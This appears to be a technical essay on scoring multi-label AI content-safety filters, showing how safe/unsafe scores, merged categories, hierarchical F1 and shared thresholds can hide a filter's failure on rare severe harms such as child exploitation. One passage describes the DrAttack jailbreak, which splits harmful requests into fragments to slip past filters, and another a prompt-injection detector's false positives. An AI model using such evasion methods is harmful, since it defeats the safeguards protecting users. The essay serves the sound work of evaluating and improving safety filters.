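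For example, suppose a message has no label with probability 0.32, only label A with probability 0.32, and both A and a severe label B with probability 0.36. The probability of A is then 0.68 and that of B is 0.36. If the labels were independent, both would apply with probability 0.68 × 0.36, or about 0.24, but here the probability is 0.36 because B never occurs without A. The table shows the average score of each possible prediction, counting a correct empty prediction as 1 for Jaccard and F1.

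| Prediction | Hamming loss (two labels) | Subset loss | Jaccard | Per-item F1 | Chance that safe/unsafe is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A only | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| A and B | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The best prediction under Hamming loss is A alone. This loss adds up errors label by label, so it is lowest on average when the filter flags only labels whose own probability exceeds 1/2, and B's does not. Subset loss instead rewards the most probable complete set, which is A and B. That set is also the best prediction under Jaccard and F1, by a narrow margin. The safe/unsafe score is the same whether or not the filter adds B, so a developer who tunes a filter on that score has no incentive to get B right.

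Subset loss does not necessarily protect severe categories. It led to B only because that combination was the most likely one. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three labels, each of which applies with probability 9/16. The most likely single outcome, with probability 1/4, is that none applies. The best prediction under subset loss is therefore no label, and a safety filter that followed this rule would let the message through even though at least one label applies with probability 3/4.

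Waegeman and colleagues calculated how far expected per-item F1 can fall below the best possible value when there are more than two labels and predictions are chosen by a different loss. Choosing by Hamming loss can reduce it by as much as 0.5. For subset loss, the maximum reduction grows with the number of labels, and their formula gives 0.92 for 15 labels. These are the worst cases across all possible probability distributions, and the problem is smaller for ordinary messages. For example, if one set of labels has a probability above 1/2, choosing by either Hamming or subset loss gives that set.

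Wu and Zhu also found less conflict in practice than the theory suggests. With few labels, methods trained to reduce Hamming loss often do at least as well on subset loss (exact match) as methods trained for it directly. Wu and Zhu explain this with bounds on a trained model's error on new data. The bound on subset loss grows in proportion to the number of labels when a developer trains for Hamming loss, but only with the square root of that number when the developer trains for subset loss, so direct training has the advantage when there are many labels.

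A filter also doesn't have to model dependence between categories to benefit from learning them together. Read (2022) notes in *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* that joint models often beat separate ones even on Hamming loss, which in theory requires no knowledge of dependence. One reason is that sharing parameters between labels discourages overfitting. In Read's simulations with unrelated labels, one form of joint estimation brought only slight gains unless there were many labels or very few training examples. A rare harm usually has few training examples, so it could benefit. But the method pulls estimates towards zero, and although this is right for most labels on most messages, it could make a filter miss more of a rare harm.

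Severity has to be accounted for separately, by assigning a loss to each kind of error. Suppose missing B is ten times as bad as flagging it wrongly, so the losses are 10 and 1. If p is the probability of B, leaving it out has an expected loss of 10p and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. In the example p is 0.36, so the expected loss is 3.6 for leaving B out and 0.64 for flagging it. With these losses, the filter should flag B even though B is probably absent. The calculation needs only the probability of B, because the losses for the two labels add up.

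### A common label can conceal a failing rare one

The safe/unsafe score causes a different problem when labels tend to occur together. Suppose a test set has 100 child-exploitation messages, of which 80 also carry the label "sexual content". The filter catches 76 of those 80 because it detects sexual content, but it catches only four of the other 20.

| Messages about child exploitation | Number | Caught | Safe/unsafe recall |
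|---|---|---|---|
| Also labelled sexual content | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Not labelled sexual content | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The filter mostly recognises sexual content, but a reader who sees a recall of 80% for child exploitation will probably assume that it can recognise child exploitation. Own-category recall is the share of a category's messages that receive that category's own label. If only the four messages in the second row received the child-exploitation label, own-category recall would be 4%.

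Reporting each category separately doesn't fix this problem. Recall for child exploitation still looks acceptable because it counts flags from any category. It also depends on how many of the messages carry the common label. If only 20 of the 100 did, and the filter performed as before within each group, it would catch 19 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, and recall would fall from 80% to 35%. In the original set, the 20 messages without sexual language might include requests for help gaining a child's trust, which a filter that looks for sexual content is unlikely to flag.

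GuardZoo contains a message of the kind in the first row, a story from ToxicChat in which a hypnotist manipulates a teenage girl during an adults-only show. Annotators labelled it as sexual content, child abuse and non-violent unethical behaviour. Much of the text supports the sexual-content label, but the child-abuse label depends only on the girl's age. A filter could miss her age and still correctly classify the message as unsafe.

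A wrong label matters less if the message is blocked anyway. *GLiGuard*, for example, uses fixed rules to combine its predictions about harm categories and jailbreak strategies into one verdict. If an operator blocks everything that such a filter calls unsafe, the user sees the same refusal whichever category was predicted, and safe/unsafe recall measures what the operator cares about. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* suits this use because it always returns a verdict on the input and lists the violated categories only on request. Even here, the operator should know about the 20% recall in the second row, because the messages the filter misses get through.

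The label matters much more when categories trigger different responses. An operator might send child exploitation messages to a specialist team, offer support resources for self-harm and refuse requests for pornography. In the example, the specialist team would receive four of the 100 messages. Anyone who used the filter's labels to track how often people attempt child exploitation would also count four.

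The consequences are worst if the operator turns a category off. A platform for adult fiction may allow sexual content while still forbidding child exploitation. The 76 messages that the filter caught only as sexual content would then pass, and recall for child exploitation would drop from 80% to 4%. Nobody could foresee this from the safe/unsafe score. Some testers have begun to examine filters under changing rules. The test set in *SingGuard* (2026) includes 2,000 examples with their own sets of rules, to check whether a filter applies the rules it is given or a taxonomy it has memorised.

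### What GuardZoo found

GuardZoo allows a direct comparison between recognising harm and naming its category. Mo and colleagues built it from 32,460 items, 16,037 safe and 16,423 unsafe, in nine existing datasets, including Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and records of agents using tools. The datasets used different harm categories, and some had none, so Mo and colleagues drew up a common list of 15, merging some that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

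Mo and colleagues then relabelled everything in two phases. First, three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) each labelled every item safe or unsafe and listed the categories it violated. If all three agreed on both, their answer was accepted, which settled 20,133 items, or 62%. Human annotators then decided the remaining 12,327. This saves a great deal of work, but if all three models labelled a message only as sexual content and missed child abuse, no annotator would have seen the message.

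The categories differ greatly in size. Of the 10,647 unsafe items with only one label, 2,259 are labeled hate speech, discrimination or harassment, and 70 are labeled child abuse. These 70 are like the 20 messages in the example above, because no other label can help a filter catch them.

Mo and colleagues held out two sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, and used 80% of the rest for training and 20% for testing. They tested filters both as released ("zero-shot") and after further training on GuardZoo's labels ("fine-tuned"). Unsafe F1 measures the safe/unsafe verdict on all items. The category scores cover only the truly unsafe items, so false alarms on safe messages don't lower them. All figures are percentages.

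| Filter | Condition | Unsafe F1 | Micro category F1 | Macro category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | zero-shot | 69.9 | 13.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | zero-shot | 80.2 | 37.5 | 26.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | zero-shot | 75.6 | 48.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | fine-tuned | 90.5 | 70.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | fine-tuned | 91.3 | 71.8 | 70.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | fine-tuned | 90.9 | 71.1 | 69.7 |
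| RouteGuard 8B | fine-tuned | 91.5 | 72.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | fine-tuned, held-out sources | 66.1 | 46.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | fine-tuned, held-out sources | 36.9 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | fine-tuned, held-out sources | 65.6 | 44.3 | 24.5 |
| RouteGuard 8B | fine-tuned, held-out sources | 66.3 | 53.0 | 30.4 |

We can learn little from the very low zero-shot category scores about whether the filters notice particular harms. Llama Guard 3 was trained on its own 14 categories, while GuardZoo uses a different set of 15. A filter may recognise a harm but lose credit because it uses another name or draws the category boundary elsewhere. Mo and colleagues attribute the low scores to this difficulty of adapting to a new taxonomy without training. *GSPR* (2025), which presents another filter, likewise found that Llama Guard 3 8B failed to give the correct detailed category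 when the prompt format changed.

*UniGuard* (2026) also avoids such mismatches by reducing the labels of competing filters to "safe" and "unsafe". *ThinkGuard* (2025) notes that WildGuard, a filter that names no categories, is hard to compare directly with multi-label filters because its F1 has to be calculated differently.

The fine-tuned results are more informative because these filters have learned GuardZoo's categories. Their unsafe F1 is about 91%, but their category F1 is around 70%. The two scores cover different sets of items, so the gap doesn't directly measure the share of wrong labels. But it suggests that filters often recognise a message as harmful and then name the wrong categories or only some of the right ones. The labels themselves may explain part of the gap, since three capable language models fully agreed on only 62% of the items.

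After fine-tuning, Qwen3Guard 0.6B trails the 4B version by 1.6 percentage points on unsafe F1 and 1.4 on micro F1, but by 7.3 on macro F1. The smaller filter is evidently much worse in some of the less common categories.

The same Llama Guard 3 8B decisions on the held-out sources score 84.8% on safe/unsafe accuracy, 66.1% on unsafe F1, 46.4% on micro F1 and 28.9% on macro F1. A publisher could truthfully report any of the four. The macro F1 may be artificially low because Mo and colleagues average over all 15 categories, and ToxicChat and OpenAI's set may contain no examples of some, such as agent safety.

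RouteGuard is Mo and colleagues' own system. A router sends each message to one or more of five specialist filters, which cover agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Each specialist returns only labels from its own field, and RouteGuard combines them. If the router selects no specialist, the message counts as safe. On familiar sources, RouteGuard's gain over the best ordinary filter is less than half a percentage point on either category score. On the held-out sources, RouteGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B are practically tied on unsafe F1, at 66.3% and 66.1%, but RouteGuard is 6.6 points ahead on micro F1.

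RouteGuard's design creates its own version of the co-label problem. One specialist covers social risks, including sexual content, and another covers physical harm, including child abuse. If the router sends a message involving both sexual content and child abuse only to the social-risk specialist, RouteGuard cannot apply the child-abuse label, but it will still flag the message as unsafe if that specialist detects the sexual content.

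Using separate specialists also makes updates easier. Mo and colleagues introduced the five fields one at a time and found that ordinary filters, retrained on each new field, became worse at naming categories. RouteGuard did better because its existing specialists stayed unchanged. The comparison somewhat favours RouteGuard, because its router was retrained on a sample from all the fields, old and new.

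RouteGuard's overall macro F1 of 71.0% doesn't rule out a failure on child abuse, because it would be the same if child abuse scored zero and the other 14 categories averaged 76%. The results by field are more reassuring. The small specialist on physical harm has a macro F1 of 78.6% over five categories, including child abuse. If none of the other four exceeds 90%, child abuse must score at least 33%. That is still a wide range for such a severe harm, and only a separate score for child abuse would narrow it.

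### Test sets that give each message only one label

Many test sets can't show whether a filter finds every harm in a message, because they list only one harm per message. *Omni-UBench* (2026) gives each item a safe/unsafe verdict and a single risk category. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) assigns one of 15 harm categories to each item outside its safest level, and *SingGuard* pairs each example with one category or rule.

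*Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a message about running an illegal ring that trades child-abuse material. The original dataset labels the message only as illegal activity, so the evaluator records a false positive when a filter correctly flags child exploitation as well.

Missing labels in a test set can reverse the ranking of two filters. Suppose 100 messages involve both illegal activity and child exploitation, but the test set lists only illegal activity. A filter that flags both harms every time can rank below one that flags only illegal activity, because its correct flags for child exploitation are counted as false positives.

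| Filter's labels | Per-item F1, one true label listed | Per-item F1, both listed |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity and child exploitation | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Illegal activity only | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With the incomplete labels, the filter that never detects child exploitation gets a perfect score. Training on such labels makes the problem worse. A missing label usually counts as a "no", so the filter learns to classify these messages as not involving child exploitation.

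To measure the effect, Kou and colleagues relabelled the validation and test parts of three datasets, 15,063 items in all. Ten experts marked every category that applied to each item, and a majority vote decided the final labels. This produced 24,034 labels, about 1.6 per item. An earlier detector that had done well with single labels did less well when tested against the full set. Its mean average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks true labels above false ones, was 0.445, compared with 0.503 for Kou and colleagues' method.

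Full labels are expensive, so Kou and colleagues used them only for validation and testing. For each of the 88,762 training examples, annotators labeled only the most salient category, and the method infers the missing labels. This is a sensible way to save money, but the most salient harm in a message may not be the most severe.

If the labels in a single-label test set are correct, an evaluator can still measure own-category recall by checking whether the filter assigns each message its listed category. Precision and F1 are less trustworthy, because some apparent false positives may be correct. Recall for a category also leaves out every message in which the annotators judged another harm more salient, so it may not apply to child exploitation that appears alongside a more obvious offence.

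## What is lost when narrow harm categories are merged into broader ones?

A test set can list every harm in every message and still hide a weakness if its categories are too broad. A score for "weapons" might cover both pistols and anthrax. A filter that misjudges every message about anthrax can still score well if most of the messages are about pistols.

Many taxonomies are trees. The root stands for harm in general, the broad harms sit just below it, and these divide into narrower categories down to the leaves, which are the narrowest. *SingGuard*, for example, has 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 fine-grained risks. The filter in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a four-level tree with 9 dimensions and 28 categories. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013) explain in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* that an item in a category also belongs to all its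 ancestors, the categories above it. They also cover hierarchies in which a category can have several parents. Child grooming, for instance, could sit under both sexual content and child abuse.

An evaluator can score a filter on narrow categories, where only the exact category counts as correct, or on broad ones, where any narrow category within the right broad one counts. A compromise is to give partial credit for a wrong narrow category that is close to the right one.

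### Partial credit for a nearby category

Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili, in *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*, defined hierarchical precision and recall for sorting biomedical articles by gene function. The evaluator adds to each item's true labels all their ancestors, and does the same for the predicted labels. The root stays out, because every item belongs to it. If T is the resulting set of true labels for an item and P the set of predicted ones, then, summing over all items:

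Hierarchical precision = Σ (labels in both T and P) / Σ (labels in P)

Hierarchical recall = Σ (labels in both T and P) / Σ (labels in T)

Hierarchical F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a test set has 90 messages about firearms and 10 about biological weapons, both leaf categories under "weapons", and a filter labels all 100 as firearms. The true labels T and predicted labels P share "weapons" and "firearms" for each firearms message, but only "weapons" for each biological weapons message. T and P each contain 200 labels in total and share 90 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 190, so hierarchical precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. Leaf accuracy is 0.90 and parent accuracy is 1.00, but recall for biological weapons is 0.

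The table shows how the scores would change if the filter treated the ten biological messages differently. The filter labels the firearms messages correctly in every row.

| Label for the ten biological messages | Leaf accuracy | Hierarchical F1 | Parent accuracy | Safe/unsafe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weapons, with no leaf | 0.90 | 0.974 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
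| Firearms | 0.90 | 0.950 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Card fraud, a leaf under fraud | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Recall for biological weapons is zero in every row but the first, yet hierarchical F1 never falls below 0.90. As with Hamming loss, labeling the biological weapons messages as fraud scores worse than labeling them as safe, even though the fraud label would at least get them blocked.

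Partial credit also depends on an assumption about severity. Kiritchenko and colleagues wanted to penalize mistakes near the top of the tree more heavily because they thought an error ten levels down was much less harmful than one at the top. That is reasonable for gene functions, where their hierarchies were 8 to 12 levels deep. In a harm taxonomy, the most important distinction may be at the bottom, such as between firearms and biological weapons, or between adult pornography and child abuse material.

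A score reported as ordinary F1 may also be hierarchical F1. Plaud, Labeau and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* that the two are equal, whether pooled (micro) or averaged per item, whenever every prediction includes all the ancestors of its labels. If the filter in the example returns both "weapons" and "firearms", and the evaluator counts parent and leaf labels equally, micro F1 is 0.95. Macro F1 would be 0.65 over the three labels and 0.47 over the two leaves.

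### How the shape of the tree affects the score

Hierarchical F1 can rise without any change in the filter's decisions. If the taxonomy's designers put "weapons" under a new category, "physical harm", a message about biological weapons that the filter labels as firearms has two of three labels right instead of one of two. Hierarchical F1 then rises from 0.950 to 0.967, and adding another level would raise it to 0.975.

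Kosmopoulos and colleagues object to this effect and propose measures based on the lowest common ancestor, the lowest category that contains both the true label and the predicted one. For firearms and biological weapons, that is "weapons". The evaluator adds to each label only the categories above it, up to and including "weapons", so precision, recall and F1 for the mislabelled message are all 0.5, however many levels lie above. The average over the 100 messages is 0.95 in each version of the tree. These measures also handle categories with several parents better. In one of Kosmopoulos and colleagues' examples, giving the wrong label a second parent lowers hierarchical F1 from 0.67 to 0.57, although the mistake is the same. The lowest-common-ancestor F1 stays at 0.5.

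Neither approach takes rarity into account. Amigó and Delgado (2022), in *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification*, argue that a mistake on an infrequent category should count for more, and that depth is a poor guide to rarity because some shallow categories are rare and some deep ones common. They propose a measure based on information content, which is −log₂ of the share of items in a category or its descendants. When each item has one true and one predicted label, the score is:

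3 × information in the common ancestor − information in the true label − information in the predicted label.

In the weapons example, the information content is 0 for weapons (every message is about them), 0.15 for firearms and 3.32 for biological weapons. Each correct firearms label adds 0.15 to the score and each biological message labelled as firearms subtracts 3.47, so the filter averages −0.21. A perfect filter would average 0.47. This is a far worse result than 0.95, but it depends on the rest of the test set. If the same 100 messages made up a tenth of a larger harmful set, recognising them as weapons would itself be informative, and the filter would score 82% of the maximum on them. The measure also gives equally rare harms the same weight, regardless of severity.

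Partial credit can also affect what a filter predicts if its developers tune it for such a score. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) derives the labels that maximise expected hierarchical F-scores, given the probability of each leaf. Suppose a filter assigns a message probability p of concerning biological weapons and 1 − p of concerning firearms, with no chance of both. Labelling the message only as firearms has an expected hierarchical F1 of 1 − p/2, while giving it both labels guarantees 0.8. Adding the biological label therefore raises the expected score only when p exceeds 0.4. With F1 on the leaves alone, the threshold would be 1/3.

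### How merging changes the weight of each harm

Suppose the taxonomy also has a self-harm parent with one leaf of 100 messages and a fraud parent with five leaves of 60 messages each. The filter still labels every weapons message as firearms, and it correctly labels 90% of the messages in each of the other six leaves. The table shows four ways to average recall over the leaves and the weight each gives to a leaf.

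| How recall is averaged | Biological weapons | Firearms | Self-harm | Each fraud leaf | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all messages | 2.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 0.90 |
| Average the eight leaves | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.80 |
| Average leaves within each parent, then parents | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 0.77 |
| Pool messages within each parent, then average parents | 3.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 0.90 |

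In the third row, each leaf has a weight of 1/(P × n), where P is the number of parents and n is the number of leaves under its parent, so dividing a harm into more leaves makes each count for less. In the fourth row, a rare leaf loses most of its weight to its more common sibling. An evaluator could call the fourth-row figure a macro-average over three categories, even though biological weapons has almost as little influence on it as on the pooled score. If the evaluator also accepted any label under the right parent, weapons would have a recall of 1.00 and the average would be 0.93.

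Amigó and Delgado raise a related objection to all averages over categories. Categories are not sampled from a larger population, as test items usually are, so the average can change considerably when someone redraws the category boundaries.

### Broad and narrow scores compared

Plaud and colleagues directly compared narrow and broad categories in a task outside AI safety, classifying Wikipedia articles. They sorted the articles into a tree of 1,186 categories, about half of which had fewer than ten articles, and then cut the tree off after its second level, which left 120 categories. A standard classifier's micro F1 rose from 85.9% to 92.9%, and its macro F1 from 45.6% to 78.4%. Cutting the tree also made methods harder to tell apart. Their own method beat the standard classifier by 8.8 percentage points on macro F1 with the full tree, but by only 1.0 point with the shortened one.

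Safety tests at different levels of detail show similar gaps, although the broad and narrow categories don't always belong to the same hierarchy. *AgentDoG* (2026) tests whether models can diagnose unsafe behaviour by AI agents, including where the risk came from and what harm it could do. The best general-purpose model named the right kind of real-world harm in 38.0% of cases, compared with 59.2% for a version of AgentDoG trained on these categories. *AgentDoG* attributes the general models' low scores to a lack of training on its taxonomy and notes that they may still detect unsafe behaviour well. But the trained model still got about four in ten cases wrong, which unfamiliar labels can't explain.

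Scores at different levels may also cover different items. *EMBGuard* (2026), which covers household and other physical hazards for robots, scores models on detecting any risk, identifying the type of risk and identifying the specific hazard. The two finer scores count only scenarios in which the model correctly detected a risk. One small model scored 10.9% on detecting risks in one test set but 16.1% on identifying hazards. With this method, a filter that detects 60% of risks and correctly classifies 80% of those would score 80% on risk type, although it correctly classified only 48% of all risky scenarios.

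### A study that merged twelve hazards into seven

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small filters to imitate Llama Guard 3 8B, so that operators could run them on ordinary processors. They merged the 12 hazards of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, into seven categories. They did this partly because public training data on some hazards, including child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons, were too thin to support a separate category, and partly because some hazards share features that a filter can detect.

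The table gives Llama Guard 3 8B's results on the study's main test set of 1,176 harmful prompts, after Cruz Filho and colleagues translated its labels into the merged categories.

| Merged category | Original hazards | Prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons | 200 | 0.775 |
| Sexual content | Sexual content, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation | 300 | 0.734 |
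| Self-harm | Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 |
| Hate and defamation | Hate, defamation | 200 | 0.513 |
| Harmful advice | Specialised advice, with a wider definition | 76 | 0.416 |
| Sensitive information | Privacy, intellectual property, plus corporate leaks | 200 | 0.389 |
| Illicit acts | Non-violent crimes | 100 | 0.384 |
| Macro-average | | 1,176 | 0.556 |

The two best scores belong to the categories that absorbed child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons, but they show little about how well the filter detects either hazard. The category that includes child sexual exploitation has an F1 of 0.734 on 300 prompts, which requires at least 174 correct flags. The category sizes suggest about 100 prompts per original hazard, so the filter could have reached 174 on the other two hazards and missed every prompt about child exploitation. There is no evidence that it did, but the published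 score doesn't rule it out. The physical harm score is slightly more informative because it requires at least 127 correct flags out of 200, so the filter must have caught at least about 27 of the roughly 100 prompts about indiscriminate weapons.

Merging also changed the weights. In a macro-average over the 12 original hazards, child exploitation and self-harm would each have counted for 8.3%. After the merger, child exploitation counts for 4.8%, about a third of its new category's weight, while self-harm, which kept its own category, counts for 14.3%.

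Llama Guard's safe/unsafe recall was 73.6% on a larger set of 5,761 harmful prompts, so it labelled about a quarter of them safe. When it missed a prompt's true category, it usually labelled the prompt safe rather than assigning it to another harm category. This suggests that confusion between harm categories was a smaller problem here than in the weapons example. However, the recall figure doesn't show which hazards the missed prompts belonged to.

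Some of the missing detail can still be recovered. The AILuminate prompts came with their original hazard labels, so anyone with the filter's outputs could count how many prompts about child exploitation it flagged as sexual content. But no one can check whether the small filters recognised these prompts as child exploitation, because the filters have only seven outputs, and a request for child abuse material would trigger the same one as a request for a pornographic story. The filter in the earlier example missed the more serious label because it flagged messages about child exploitation only as sexual content, but under the merged taxonomy its answers would be completely correct.

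### Translating one taxonomy into another

Evaluators also merge categories when they compare filters or combine datasets that use different taxonomies. Translating narrow categories into broad ones is straightforward if each narrow category fits under only one broad category. The reverse requires information that the broad label lacks. To compare with AILuminate, Cruz Filho and colleagues convert each of their categories back into all its original hazards, a method they call "lossy but consistent". A flag for sexual content then also becomes a flag for child exploitation, whether or not the message involved children.

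Some narrow categories have no broader counterpart. Cruz Filho and colleagues couldn't place 441 of their 6,802 harmful and harmless test prompts in any of the seven categories, so they left them out of the scores. They also chose not to test two other filters, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, because the results might have reflected poor translation of the labels more than the filters' abilities. They haven't measured how well their translated labels agree with independent human judgment.

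Cruz Filho and colleagues broadened AILuminate's specialised advice category into harmful advice, and every filter did badly on it. On the full test set, F1 was about 0.20 and recall about 0.14. They blame the category's definition because models of very different sizes failed in the same way, and they recommend returning to the narrower definition. They may be right, but the small filters were trained on Llama Guard's labels and could be repeating its mistakes, so their failures are not independent evidence.

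A filter may also put a harm in the wrong category because the right one is missing. *ProGuard* (2025) tested this by randomly removing half the categories from each taxonomy and asking models to recognise when an unsafe prompt fitted none of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tended to force such prompts into the remaining categories. A rise in flags for one harm could therefore come from a different harm that the taxonomy doesn't list.

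Because of these problems, it is worth collecting narrow labels even if the published categories are broad. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that narrow labels show where a filter fails and are easier to translate into an operator's own policy. They also help when a model writes the training examples, because instructions for a broad category tend to produce a few stereotypical cases. *SafeAtlas-VL* uses 55 subcategories to find varied examples but releases labels only for their 15 parent categories. A tester who relies on those labels can't calculate recall for each subcategory.

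### When merging is justified

The strongest practical reason to merge narrow categories is that they often have too few examples. Zhao, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-label Classification for Fine-level Event Extraction from Aviation Accident Reports*, used about 62,600 US accident reports that investigators had labelled with 58 broad codes and 1,432 narrow ones. Of the narrow codes, 602 had fewer than ten examples. The best micro F1 on the narrow codes was 0.55, but macro F1 for codes with 10 to 50 examples was only 0.02 to 0.04. A safety filter could hardly ever apply harm labels this rare correctly. Merging also gives each category more test items, so its score depends less on a few messages.

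People can also find narrow categories hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which aviation experts struggled to distinguish closely related codes. Suppose a test set has 50 messages about biological weapons and 50 about chemical weapons, and annotators mislabel ten of each as the other. Because of those mistakes, a flawless filter would have a recall of 80% in each category, but 100% if the categories were merged.

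Merging categories loses little information if the harms are about equally severe and the operator responds to them in the same way. Biological and chemical weapons may meet both conditions, but child exploitation and adult pornography meet neither, even when few examples of child exploitation are available.

Developers can also use broad categories to help a filter learn narrow ones without merging them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to predict the broad codes first and use them to guide its predictions of the narrow ones. Their best version raised macro F1 from 0.17 to 0.21 for codes with 100 to 200 examples, but brought no improvement for codes with fewer than 50. For harms that rare, a filter may be able to learn only the broad category, but testers can still keep the narrow labels in the test set and count how many messages with each label the filter flags.

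## How do decision thresholds affect which categories are missed?

A filter can miss a rare harm even when that harm has its own category and plenty of test messages, because the filter's scores for that category seldom reach the threshold. Filters that score each category separately usually base the safe/unsafe verdict on the highest score, as *DuoGuard* does. The *Llama Guard* paper uses the same rule to evaluate moderation services that return a score per category. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the highest score is equivalent to applying it to every category.

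Using the same threshold for every category works well only if harmful messages score about as high in one category as in another. Suppose the scores of truly harmful messages are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.0 in a common category and from 0.1 to 0.7 in a rare one. A shared threshold of 0.5 catches (1.0 − 0.5)/0.6, or 83%, of the harmful messages in the common category but only (0.7 − 0.5)/0.6, or 33%, of those in the rare one. Lowering the rare category's threshold to 0.2 would raise its share to 83% as well.

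### What a lower threshold costs

The lower threshold also flags more safe messages, and only a test on safe messages can show how many. The false-positive rates in this table are invented to illustrate what an operator would need to know.

| Threshold, common / rare | Recall, common | Recall, rare | Safe messages flagged as common harm | Safe messages flagged as rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
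| 0.5 / 0.5 | 83% | 33% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 / 0.2 | 100% | 83% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 / 0.2 | 83% | 83% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Lowering only the rare category's threshold flags another 0.9% of safe messages. The rarer the harm, the more false alarms this adds for each extra harmful message caught. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives estimates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where self-harm accounts for 0.05% of the content and sexual content for 5.93%. If the rare harm is self-harm, there are about 500 harmful messages for every million safe ones. The lower threshold would catch 250 more of the harmful messages and raise 9,000 more false alarms, or 36 per extra catch. For a harm as common as sexual content, the same gain in recall would add only about one false alarm for every three extra catches.

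An operator who counts all errors equally would therefore leave the self-harm threshold at 0.5. An operator might accept 36 false alarms if each flag shows the user a helpline number, but probably not if it closes the user's account.

Moving a threshold helps only if the filter scores harmful messages higher than safe ones. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a case where it did, involving DrAttack, a jailbreak that splits a harmful request into fragments. The filter scored these prompts far lower than other attacks, but a threshold of 0.03 caught all of them, and none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, though, and harmless questions about dangerous subjects would be a harder test.

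*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes the opposite case in a detector of malicious instructions aimed at AI agents. Half of the scores for one group of false positives were between 0.45 and 0.52, and raising the threshold enough to remove them would also have removed a similar number of correct flags.

### Calibration and scarce training examples

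A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of harm. For example, 30% of the messages that a calibrated filter scores at 0.3 for self-harm are about self-harm.

Calibrated scores tend to be low for a rare harm because they depend on how common the category is as well as on the message's wording. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message belongs to a category are the category's odds in the data multiplied by how many times more often such wording occurs inside the category than outside it. The first version of *Llama Guard* was built on 13,997 labelled prompts, 3,915 of them on criminal planning and only 89 on suicide and self-harm. If a filter is calibrated to these proportions, a message whose wording is 20 times more common inside the category than outside would score about 0.89 for criminal planning but only 0.11 for suicide and self-harm.

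| Category | Share of prompts | Odds before reading | Odds after reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 28.0% | 0.388 | 7.77 | 0.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.6% | 0.0064 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but with a shared threshold of 0.5 the filter catches the first message and misses the second. A lower threshold for self-harm would fix this, but not if the filter was trained on too few examples to recognise the wording at all.

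The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine filters on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) and found that the filters tended to be overconfident. Even the best had an average expected calibration error of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Newer filters are not clearly better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B. Its own filter averaged 8.8%, the lowest of the 13 it compares.

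These figures measure the safe/unsafe verdict, and a low ECE can hide a badly calibrated category, just as a micro-average hides low recall. Suppose a filter makes 1,000 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.95. It correctly classifies 941 of 990 common messages but only one of ten messages involving a rare harm. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, so its ECE is 0.8%, but its confidence on the rare harm is 85 percentage points too high.

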